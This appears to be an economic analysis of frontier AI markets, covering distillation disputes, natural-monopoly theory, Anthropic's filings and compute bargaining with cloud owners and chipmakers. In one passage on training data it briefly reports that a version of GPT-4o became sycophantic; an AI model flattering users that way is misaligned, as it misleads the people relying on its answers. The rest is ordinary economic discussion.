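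Distillation could account for much of this, partly because the figure for Kimi leaves out the computing that went into any stronger model Kimi learned from. But Moonshot may also have had unusually good methods or prepared more carefully for the benchmarks. Epoch AI also calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

### The dispute over distillation

The US government attributes the most importance to distillation. In a September 2026 advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and call distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies say the companies extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests, often sent via resellers known as transfer stations, which hide where a request comes from.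 They also say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. This defends the practice but leaves open how much it has contributed to Chinese models.

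In November, Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which show increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

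The advisory is good evidence that distillation happened on a large scale, but weaker evidence that it was decisive. It lists twelve models from which DeepSeek took data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after the original R1 and V3. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but they can't explain its breakthrough in January 2025.

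The amount of text copied from a model isn't enough to tell how much the copying helps a follower. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, so 100 billion would be about half a percent of what a follower needs for the first stage of training. Yet around 4 billion tokens are enough to distil much of R1's reasoning into another model. A small amount of the right data can help a great deal at the end of training, but only if the developer has already built a good model.

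The speed of some recent releases also counts against the strongest version of the claim. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 after 64 days. If a full training run takes about three months, Moonshot must have started before Fable 5.1 was available. It could have used Fable 5.1's answers for a final round of training, or learned from older models, but it must already have been close to matching Fable 5.1.

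The leaders' decisions may provide better evidence of how much followers depend on distillation. The leaders could stop outsiders from distilling their strongest models by not releasing them, or by selling access only to customers they trust. Progress in open-weight models should then slow noticeably if distillation is the core of the followers' strategy, but continue at roughly the present pace if it is one factor among several.

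## Whether the cost of compute makes AI a natural monopoly

If rivals can match a new model within months, its developer has little time to recover what it spent. Some economists and lawyers nevertheless expect training costs to limit the market to one or very few firms. They rely on the theory of natural monopoly, whose usual examples are railways and power grids.

### The cost condition

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply any quantity that buyers want more cheaply than two or more firms could by sharing it. If C(Q) is the cost of producing Q units, the condition is

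C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

for every way of dividing the output. Economists call this subadditivity. The simplest cost function that satisfies it has a fixed cost F, which a firm pays once, and a constant marginal cost c for each unit:

C(Q) = F + cQ

Two firms that split the output spend 2F + cQ between them, so the second firm adds F to the total cost without adding any output.

The developer described earlier has a model that costs $1 billion to create and $2 per thousand answers to run. If buyers want a trillion answers, one firm can supply them for $3 billion, while two firms would need $4 billion, a third more. If buyers want a hundred trillion, one firm would need $201 billion and two would need $202 billion, only half a percent more.

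Competition between two such firms is unstable if buyers see no difference between their products. Each firm gains by undercutting the other until the price falls to c (Bertrand competition), and at that price neither recovers F. One eventually leaves the market, and the survivor can raise its price until entry becomes attractive again.

High fixed costs don't always have this effect. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the example of a ping-pong ball factory. Once it reaches full capacity, a second firm may be able to build the next factory as cheaply as the first firm could. But a trained model never reaches full capacity, because its owner can copy it onto more chips. With the cost function above, subadditivity therefore holds at every quantity, as it does for novels, films and most software. Few people worry about a natural monopoly in novels, so subadditivity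 alone is not much reason to worry about one in AI. The size of F relative to the market and whether buyers treat the products as interchangeable matter more.

### The case for concentration

The legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in 2022 that machine learning has the cost structure of a natural monopoly. Training a model takes a great deal of computation but answering a query takes little, so the average cost of a query keeps falling as use grows. He accepted that ordinary software has a similar structure, but with fixed costs so small that competitors waste little by duplicating them. He thought the fixed costs of training could be large enough for that duplication to waste much more.

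His second argument is that the first application in a market collects data from its users before any competitor can, uses the data to improve, and so attracts more users. This is a network effect, meaning that a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. Narechania and another legal scholar, Ganesh Sitaraman, concluded that governments should act before a monopolist becomes powerful enough to resist.

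In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) put the cost of GPT-4 at about $100 million and that of Google's Gemini at $630 million. They noted that the cost of the most advanced models had roughly tripled each year. If that continued, a company might spend over $1 trillion on one model before 2030. They also pointed to economies of scope. The same model can edit text, plan holidays and find errors in code, so its developer can spread one fixed cost over many markets.

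Korinek and Vipra expected the market to split into two tiers. At the frontier, the price of compute would leave a few well-funded companies with some market power, while many firms would compete hard to sell less advanced models. In early 2024, even the frontier was close to Bertrand competition, with OpenAI and Google charging barely enough to cover their running costs. Korinek and Vipra worried about what would happen as fixed costs rose and the leaders benefited from their stocks of chips and data and from customers' reluctance to switch.

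The forecast of two tiers has held up fairly well, but the early leaders' advantages were weaker than they looked. OpenAI's models accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI in 2023. In Korinek and Vipra's ranking by test scores, Anthropic came sixth, behind Mistral, Inflection and the Chinese company 01.AI. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was earning $17 billion. It had funding from Amazon and Google, so a start-up without such backers might not have managed this.

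### Goldstein and Salib's reply

Goldstein and Salib argue that training costs aren't much of a barrier to entry when compared with revenue. They assume that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train and that OpenAI spent perhaps $5 billion a year on answering users, against revenue of more than $10 billion in 2025.

This comparison leaves out most of what OpenAI spent. According to the reported accounts summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Goldstein and Salib attribute such losses to investment in research and growth rather than to the failure of earlier models. They are probably right, but a developer has to keep doing research to stay at the frontier. That research is therefore a fixed cost, like the final training run, and a competitor has to pay for much of it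 again.

Goldstein and Salib mainly argue that fast followers can come close to the best model with far less compute. They cite Ho and colleagues' estimate that the compute needed for a given capability halves about every eight months, and add that capability rises only slowly with compute. They imagine that the cost of laying rail had halved every eight months in the nineteenth century. A second company could then have built a line a few years after the first for a small fraction of the price. Two lines would still have been wasteful, but the waste would soon have been too small to matter.

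The analogy works for buyers who want the same service year after year, as a freight customer in 1890 wanted the same journey as in 1880. A company that only needs to summarise documents can wait for a cheap model that does it well. But a software company may want the best AI programmer it can get, and will pay more for a model that is a few months ahead. Goldstein and Salib accept that a leader can charge monopoly prices for tasks that no open-weight model can do. How much power this gives the leader depends on how valuable those tasks are and how long it takes before followers' models can do them too.

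Goldstein and Salib think the network-effect argument about data is out of date. Developers now improve models largely by reinforcement learning in virtual environments that engineers build, so the number of users a company has matters little. Training too much on users' reactions can even do harm, as when OpenAI found that a version of GPT-4o had become sycophantic. User data might matter again if models learned trades such as an electrician's by watching people and directing their work.

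This reply weakens the argument from network effects but strengthens the one from fixed costs. A training environment is expensive to build but costs almost nothing to reuse, so it adds to the fixed cost, F.

Goldstein and Salib also point out that models differ. Some people prefer Claude's manner to ChatGPT's, and one model may be better at code while the other is better at mathematics. Subadditivity compares the costs of producing the same output. If buyers value variety, the second firm's fixed cost F provides some of that variety, and both firms can charge more than their running costs without losing every customer.

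Finally, Goldstein and Salib argue that some market power may be desirable. They draw on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, which holds that innovation is greatest when firms face enough competition to push them but not so much that they can't profit from a discovery. An industry with about four companies at the frontier and followers a few months behind might be close to that level of competition. Goldstein and Salib therefore think the best response even to a natural monopoly in AI may be to do nothing for now. They particularly oppose regulating developers like utilities, by setting prices and quality standards, because nobody can predict which research will succeed. The mechanism is plausible, but they don't measure how much competition is best. A lead of a few months could be too short to pay for frontier research, or longer than necessary.

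### What a six-month lead has to earn

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a leading developer spends $10 billion on a model and a follower matches it six months later for $1 billion. Serving the market costs $2 billion a month in chip time, whichever model people use. Until the follower arrives, the leader's only competition is an older model sold at its running cost. After that, competition pushes the leader's price down to its running cost too.

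The leader has six months to earn $10 billion above its running costs, which come to $12 billion over that time. It must therefore sell $22 billion worth of answers, and its margin has to be 10 ÷ 22, or about 45% of revenue. With a lag of *t* months, fixed cost F and monthly running costs K, the formula is

required margin = F ÷ (F + K × *t*)

If the follower needs only three months, the required margin rises to about 63%. If it needs a year, the margin falls to 29%.

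The leader can't set this margin freely, because customers will switch to the older model if the best one costs too much. Let *p* be the premium customers will pay for the best model, as a percentage of running costs. The leader's profit is then *p* × K × *t* − F. The table shows this profit in billions of dollars.

| Premium buyers will pay | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
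| 25% | −8.5 | −7 | −4 |
| 50% | −7 | −4 | +2 |
| 100% | −4 | +2 | +14 |
| 200% | +2 | +14 | +38 |

A developer whose lead lasts half as long earns just as much from it if buyers will pay twice the premium for the leading model. The length of the lead in months therefore can't show by itself whether being first is profitable.

If the price falls all the way to running costs, the follower never recovers its $1 billion. A follower that foresaw this and cared only about profit would stay out, and the leader would keep its premium for longer. Fast following can therefore continue only if prices stay somewhat above running costs, or if followers have another motive, such as publicity or the sale of other products.

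Suppose instead that the two firms split the market and have six months before the next imitator arrives. The follower's running costs are $6 billion, so it breaks even by charging about 17% above those costs. Cheap imitation therefore keeps the price low, but still above running costs. At the same price the leader earns another $1 billion, which lowers the margin it needs during its first six months from 45% to 43%.

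With the same numbers, a developer that has to spend $10 billion on a new model every six months needs $20 billion a year to stay at the frontier. At a 100% premium, the market yields $24 billion a year above running costs, which is enough for one such developer. A market five times as large would yield $120 billion and could support up to six, provided they didn't compete the premium away. So whether the frontier is a natural monopoly could depend on the size of the market. Rising training costs reduce the number of firms only if those costs grow faster than what buyers will pay.

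### Revenue and prices in 2026

Revenue has grown very quickly so far. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by early March. The two companies' figures may not be fully comparable, because Anthropic's include the cloud companies' share of sales made through them, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

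The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic's filings for its planned sale of shares. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives the revenue figures. The compute figures in the table come from *Anthropic Updates Its Prospectus* (Lü, 2026) and from ratios that the research firm Sacra calculated.

| | Third quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
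|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.4 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | about $2.0 billion | about $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue ÷ compute | 0.7 | 2.08 | 1.72 |

Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year when open-weight models were only a few months behind. Customers evidently paid for a small lead, or for something else that open-weight models lacked, such as a good coding product. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) notes that models no more than six months old brought in over 80% of revenue. This suggests Anthropic has to recover the cost of a model quickly, though the share is high partly because the company keeps replacing its own products.

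Market power would show in prices and margins, and a company can have high revenue without it. The data company PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, at about 44% in the second quarter. At that margin, customers pay 79% more than the direct cost of serving them. After research and other expenses, but before stock-based pay and charitable charges, Anthropic kept 19% of revenue in the second quarter and 15% in the third. The memory maker SK hynix, with an operating margin of 80%, keeps far more of each dollar of AI spending it receives.

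The leaders also appear to have limited power over prices. Nolan reports that lower prices for new models and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. OpenAI halved the price of a new model on the day Anthropic first published its prospectus, according to the Chinese business outlet that employs Lü. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers large enough to bargain. About 11,900 such customers provide 74% of it, according to Sacra, and they spent an average of $2.2 million each over twelve months.

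Customers also seem to notice when a model falls behind. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47% in the third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links this to a period when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's, although a business growing this fast would have slowed eventually anyway.

Open-weight models limit what developers of closed models can charge, but that limit can still be high. In July 2026, the median open-weight model near the frontier cost about 15% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for a typical mix of input and output text. The cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost about 90% less. The 15% gap left OpenAI little room to raise GPT-5.2's price, but developers of the best closed models could charge more because their models were more capable. Prices per token can also understate the cost of using a weaker model, which may need more tokens or more attempts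 to finish the same job.

Willingness to pay has limits too. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that businesses were experiencing sticker shock by June 2026. The consultancy Bain had surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that many had not received the value they expected. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called concern about costs the fairest criticism of AI so far. Such customers would move the leader towards the top rows of the table of leads and premiums, where even a year's lead may not cover the cost of the model.

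### When running a model isn't cheap

The theory also assumes that each extra answer costs little to produce. That is true of a short answer, but an agent that works on a program for hours uses far more computation. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by the token, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), so its use of chips tends to rise with its sales.

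Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its spending on compute and infrastructure rose by $4.3 billion, or about 80 cents for each additional dollar of revenue. This ratio isn't a clean measure of marginal cost because compute spending includes research, as Sacra warns. But it is hard to reconcile with a business that spends heavily once and then produces answers at almost no cost.

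Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly on a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations and $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Short-term compute costs significantly more than similar capacity under multi-year contracts, so a developer that grows faster than it planned pays a higher price per chip for the extra capacity it rents.

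Rising marginal costs can reverse the case for a single supplier. Add a term dQ² to the cost function, so that each further unit costs more than the one before:

C(Q) = F + cQ + dQ²

Two firms that split the output equally spend 2F + cQ + dQ²/2, so one firm is cheaper only when dQ²/2 is less than F. With F = 10 and d = 0.05, for example, one firm is cheaper up to 20 units and two firms are cheaper beyond that.

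How far this applies to AI depends on why the extra chips cost more. Dividing customers between two developers helps if one has signed too few long-term contracts while the other has chips to spare. It doesn't help if chips are short worldwide, because both developers bid for the same hardware. Anthropic's trouble seems to have both causes.

Anthropic has responded by signing longer contracts. Its commitments now total about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Lü reports that some $70 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Yet Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's customers can leave at any time. About $214 billion of the $895 billion carries termination rights or depends on conditions such as the partner's financing,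 so Anthropic may end up owing less.

Long contracts make each chip-hour cheaper, but they also turn running costs into fixed costs. If demand is lower than expected, a developer with idle chips gains from any sale that brings in more than the electricity and other small costs of running them. Several developers in that position could start a price war, as airlines do when they have empty seats. This would look like fierce competition at first but might end with fewer firms.

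### Keeping the best model inside the company

These calculations all assume that developers make money by selling access to their best models. A leading developer could instead keep a model to itself and use it to develop the next one. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a business plan built on AI that improves AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

In its amended filing, Anthropic adds that it may "imminently" reach a threshold in its safety policy for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. According to Lü, the threshold is met when AI brings about as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the pace of 2018 to 2024. Anthropic hasn't found that any existing model meets it.

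Holding a model back is expensive. In the invented example, with a premium of 100%, the leader would give up $12 billion of margin over six months. If its internal work with the model extended the next model's lead from six months to twelve, the extra $12 billion it earned would only offset that loss. Holding the model back would be more profitable if the internal work extended the next lead further or made later research cheaper, or if chips were so scarce that serving customers delayed important experiments. A developer with large compute bills might be unable to wait, though Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September.

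In a footnote, Korinek and Vipra raised the extreme case of a laboratory building a model that could improve itself without human help. The laboratory's lead could keep growing and end in a large monopoly. Fast followers would then be a weaker check, because they couldn't study the model's answers or learn from using it. The leader could also pull far ahead while selling only its older models at competitive prices, so regulators would get little warning from its revenue and prices.

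## Bargaining power among chipmakers, cloud owners and AI developers

A developer that kept its best model to itself would still need chips to run it, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. If chips are the scarce input, the profit from that scarcity may go to the cloud owners who rent them out, or to the chipmakers who supply the cloud owners.

According to Cape Fear Advisors, Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI, received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 and close to half of its $34 billion in total costs. These payments probably include a share of OpenAI's revenue as well as cloud bills.

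Anthropic rents computing capacity from several companies. The table combines figures from its stock-market filings, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Way out |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | None from the minimum, even if the capacity sits idle |
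| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | Same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Same |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion through 2029 | 90 days' notice by either side, from early 2027 |

All four suppliers also develop AI models. Google, Amazon and Microsoft are both investors in Anthropic and its customers. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" and use what they learn about its business to compete with it.

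### How a landlord and a tenant split the gains

Suppose a data centre would bring a developer *v* dollars a month before rent. The developer's best alternative would leave it with a gain of *g*, and the owner's best alternative is to earn *r* from somebody else or from its own use. The developer will pay at most *v* − *g*, and the owner will accept no less than *r*. If the owner captures a fraction β of the difference, the rent is

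P = r + β(v − g − r)

With *v* = $2 billion, *g* = $0.6 billion and *r* = $0.8 billion, any rent between $0.8 billion and $1.4 billion suits both sides. An even split (β = ½) gives $1.1 billion. If another tenant offers the owner $1.2 billion, the rent rises to $1.3 billion. If instead the developer's alternative uses a different type of chip, and rewriting its software would cost $0.2 billion a month, *g* falls to $0.4 billion. The rent then rises from $1.1 billion to $1.2 billion because of the cost of moving, even though the developer never moves.

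A long contract sets the price of computing capacity according to the alternatives each side had when it signed. It protects the AI developer from losing access and the cloud owner from idle capacity, but someone has to bear the loss if demand falls. With a short contract, either side can renegotiate when the market moves in its favour.

Anthropic's rental of SpaceX's Colossus data centres illustrates most of this. The original price was $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus as quoted by Willison (2026). That is at most $5.70 an hour for each of Colossus 1's 300,000 H100-equivalents, since Anthropic also rented part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may have paid a large premium.

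*SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX ran into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. This left SpaceX with a poor alternative use for the site, which should have lowered the rent. But chips were short everywhere, so SpaceX could have looked for another tenant, and Anthropic was already rationing its subscribers' usage.

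Elon Musk said that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the deal's short term. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings and finds that they have since expanded the deal to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and that neither can give notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other. At that rate SpaceX would receive about $37 billion a year. Anthropic expects to pay about $46 billion on its longer-term commitments in the year to September 2027, so SpaceX would supply a large part of its compute. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that SpaceX could leave before Anthropic's replacement capacity arrives.

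But SpaceX would also have to find new customers for a very large number of chips. It has already had to offer a discount on the chips from a smaller lease that Anthropic declined to renew.

### Chipmakers and cloud companies

Nvidia kept about 75% of its revenue after direct production costs in its 2025 financial year, so it charged roughly four times what its products cost to make. During a shortage, it loses little if one cloud company declines to buy, because another will buy the chips.

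The cloud companies' best response is to design their own chips. Those chips are a credible alternative only if developers will run frontier models on them, so a developer's choice of chip affects the cloud company's negotiations with the chipmaker. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, a competition authority, obtained internal documents from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), says that at least one cloud company saw its partnership as a way to ensure that a major developer didn't train only on a competitor's chips. Developers also test the cloud companies' chips and help to design the next generation.

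Nvidia can also try to win over developers by investing in them. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in it, and Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Microsoft's cloud relies heavily on Nvidia chips, whereas Anthropic had depended mainly on chips from Amazon and Google.

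A cloud company that designs its own chip escapes Nvidia's margin, but it still has to pay whatever TSMC and the memory makers charge.

### Cloud companies and independent developers

Moving to another cloud can take a long time. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its software to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving it 17 months later. The FTC staff noted that Amazon's and Google's chips were available only through their own clouds, so a developer that relied on those chips could not change clouds without also changing chips.

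Anthropic has spent years building software that distributes its work among Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips. This lets it credibly threaten to move work to another provider, which can lower the rent it pays for computing even if it stays. The software is less useful when no cloud has spare capacity.

Exclusive contracts can also remove a developer's alternatives. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider when the FTC staff studied the partnership, but OpenAI has since signed with Google and Amazon. So a developer that is valuable enough can renegotiate, but a smaller one might not be able to.

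A cloud owner may know a lot about the developer that rents its chips. One cloud company in the FTC study received weekly revenue figures, and one described its partnership as a multi-year "crystal ball" into future infrastructure needs. An owner that knows how much a developer earns from each chip has a good idea of the most the developer would pay. At least one cloud company also had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. Developers try hard to stop outsiders from distilling their models this way, but a cloud owner may be able to bargain for the right to do it.

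Most of the risk of unused capacity falls on Anthropic. It must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of at least $276 billion as they deliver the capacity, while its customers had contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future business in June 2026. Kahn reports that Anthropic now offers customers lower prices if they accept multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which would pass some of the risk to them.

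One cloud company in the FTC study thought it faced little risk, because it could resell its partner's capacity or use it internally. That is reasonable if one developer fails while others are growing, but if demand for AI falls generally, everyone will try to resell at once.

Cloud owners have a weaker bargaining position when they build for a single tenant. Few developers have software ready for Amazon's Trainium chips, so Amazon might struggle to find another tenant for the campus in Indiana that it reportedly built for Anthropic. Amazon could refuse to build without a long commitment, but once the campus is built, Anthropic has more leverage over anything the contract doesn't settle.

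Anthropic is also trying to rely less on cloud owners. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners will provide land, power and buildings, and Anthropic will lease the equipment for five years at a cost of $125.2 billion before interest. But Forlini describes potential financing that includes $42 billion from Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Anthropic would gain control over how it uses the machines but still owe money to many of the same companies.

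### Parent companies and their own laboratories

An AI laboratory inside a large company that owns chips doesn't have to rent them from an outside cloud owner, and its parent bears the risk that they sit idle. But the parent could rent the chips to others instead, so when rents rise, it gives up more income by keeping them for the laboratory.

SpaceX now makes more than half its money by renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). Musk has warned his engineers that renting out the chips might be more profitable than developing new AI, and that wasting them could get people fired. He has also sidelined some internal projects, such as the image generator Grok Imagine. Renting out scarce compute has earned SpaceX a lot of money but left less compute for its own AI developer.

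Google could face the same choice between Google DeepMind and its cloud customers, who include Anthropic. It also owns a stake in Anthropic, which gives it another reason to supply the company. Google owns more AI chips than anyone else but apparently still wants more. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Google rents compute from SpaceX for $920 million a month and can end the deal on 90 days' notice from 2027.

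The laboratory can't threaten to take the chips elsewhere, but its researchers can leave. A parent company that gives them too little compute may lose them to a competitor that gives them enough.

### Investments that return as cloud spending

In many of these partnerships, a cloud company invests in a developer, and the developer agrees to spend much of the money on that company's cloud. The FTC staff call this circular spending.

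Suppose a cloud company buys a $10 billion stake in a developer, which then spends $8 billion on the company's cloud. If providing the capacity costs $4 billion, the cloud company spends a net $10 − 8 + 4 = $6 billion, and reports $8 billion of revenue that its own investment paid for. It gets the stake at a 40% discount only if the chips would otherwise have been idle. If another customer would have paid $8 billion for the same capacity, the cloud company has also given up $4 billion of profit, so the stake has cost it the full $10 billion.

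The FTC report lists these publicly reported sums up to the end of 2024:

| Partnership | Invested | Committed to the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, excluding any commitment tied to the last $4 billion invested |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

One cloud company said publicly that it negotiated investments and cloud contracts separately, but in the internal documents, another listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for a partnership.

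The commitments have since become much larger than the investments. In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion more in Anthropic, and up to another $20 billion if Anthropic reaches milestones. With the $8 billion Amazon invested earlier, that comes to at most $33 billion, less than a third of the $110 billion that Anthropic has now committed to pay Amazon. Other investors or Anthropic's customers will have to supply the rest.

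The best test of whether circular spending is a problem is probably whether customers can pay AI developers enough to cover their computing costs. OpenAI's reported cloud bill in 2025 was larger than its revenue, but Anthropic's customers paid enough in the third quarter of 2026 to cover its compute and infrastructure.

If customers stopped paying, the cloud companies would lose both as suppliers and as shareholders. Amazon's gains on its Anthropic stock contributed most of a $12.3 billion increase it reported for one quarter, and such gains can reverse. The companies have also borrowed heavily. The Bank of England expects them to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

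The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to others. The warning is mainly about the financial system, but a crash would also affect bargaining power. Companies with cash could buy data centres cheaply, while a developer with large fixed commitments might have to sell itself to one of the companies it rents computing power from. Some of the FTC's documents show that companies had already considered a cloud company acquiring its partner.

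### What competition remedies would change

The FTC staff examined only three partnerships and did not conclude that any of them was illegal or harmed competition. Their report appeared in the last days of the Biden administration, and Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) describes the report's significance under Trump as uncertain.

Merger control is the most established remedy. *Compute and Antitrust* (Belfield, 2023) discusses Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm, whose processor designs many of Nvidia's competitors license. The European Commission worried that Nvidia could restrict access to the designs, and that Arm's customers would stop sharing confidential information with a company owned by their rival. Nvidia promised to keep Arm neutral, but the Commission rejected the offer as inadequate. Regulators in Britain and the United States also objected, and Nvidia abandoned the deal.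 Because chips are sold worldwide, one important regulator can often block such a deal everywhere.

Developers have the same two worries about cloud companies, but merger control may not apply to their partnerships. Britain's competition authority examined all three partnerships in the FTC study and decided in 2024 and 2025 that none qualified for a merger investigation. Merger control might still stop a cloud company from buying its partner outright, but it wouldn't change existing contracts.

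A non-discrimination duty would require cloud companies to offer outside developers the same terms as their own laboratories or partners. In the formula above, it would raise *g*, the tenant's alternative. Equal prices wouldn't be enough. If Google charged DeepMind and everyone else $20 an hour for a chip, DeepMind's payment would stay within Google, while other developers would lose the $20. The duty would therefore also have to cover who gets chips when there aren't enough. The internal documents suggest why this matters. One cloud company complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were hoarding scarce chips, and one couldn't serve start-ups that needed chips only for short periods.

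Governments could instead separate cloud businesses from model businesses. An independent cloud company would have no AI laboratory of its own to favour and no competing model to improve with its customers' secrets. Belfield mentions a different remedy, splitting one cloud provider into two with similar data centres. That would give customers another provider to bargain with, but each new company could still have its own laboratory. Belfield thinks compute suits such remedies because regulators can count and divide data centres more easily than talent or data. Neither kind of separation would produce more chips, so the price of renting compute might stay high until supply caught up with demand.

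### When integration helps competition

Separation could also protect companies further up the chain from competition. Google did enough computing of its own to justify designing TPUs before it had outside customers. It now rents them to Anthropic, which makes Anthropic less dependent on Nvidia. If regulators had kept Google's cloud, chips and models apart from the start, Nvidia might face less competition today.

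Integration can also lower prices by removing one of two markups. Suppose developers want 100 − *p* units of compute at price *p*, each unit costs 20 to produce, and a single chipmaker sells to a single cloud company. The chipmaker maximizes its profit by charging the cloud company 60. The cloud company then charges developers 80 and sells 20 units, for a combined profit of 1,200. If one company did both jobs, it would charge developers 60, sell 40 units and make 1,600.

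This result holds only if the integrated company can produce the extra 20 units. If memory or packaging limits output to 20, it also charges 80, and integration only changes who gets the profit. So Google's chips can weaken Nvidia's position during a shortage, but developers may see little of the benefit until the factories expand. The benefit also depends on Google continuing to rent out its chips. Google could reserve them for DeepMind if Anthropic became too strong a competitor, although it would lose rent and reduce the value of its stake in Anthropic.

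### Public compute beside private fleets

Governments can also give developers an alternative by supplying compute themselves. The table compares two of Europe's largest public machines for AI with private ones. Each chip in the public machines counts as roughly one H100.

| System | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Britain, opened 2025 | 5,400 |
| JUPITER, Germany, opened 2025 | 24,000 |
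| SpaceX's Colossus 1 | 300,000 |
| OpenAI's rented fleet, end of 2025 | 1.7 million |
| Google's chips, end of 2025 | 5 million |

India instead subsidises private suppliers, and by late 2025 its programme offered about 38,000 chips of various kinds. In 2025 the European Union announced a larger plan, for up to five sites with around 100,000 advanced chips each. If these were Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, the five sites together would have the equivalent of 1.25 million H100s, less than OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The planned €20 billion fund is only a few per cent of what the five hyperscalers were on course to spend in 2026.

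Public compute on this scale won't lower the rent that Anthropic pays, but it can help universities and start-ups a lot because, as Barnett found, researchers can invent many important methods on a few chips. It could even train a respectable model. At 30% utilisation, Isambard-AI could perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in three months, roughly twice what Moonshot needed for the final training run of Kimi K2.5, though only a fortieth of what Grok 4 needed. But training such a model would occupy the whole machine for those months, plus more time for experiments, while hundreds of other researchers waited.

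### Countries that cannot train frontier models

The five developers with the most compute all belong to American companies, and the next largest are mostly Chinese. Vili Lehdonvirta and colleagues at Oxford have found that the big cloud companies offer AI chips in only about thirty countries. A government that hosts a data centre with these chips can tax it, regulate it and refuse it electricity, but a foreign owner usually decides who uses the chips. A government with cheap power or good sites can bargain for a reserved share of the capacity, and its position is strongest before construction begins.

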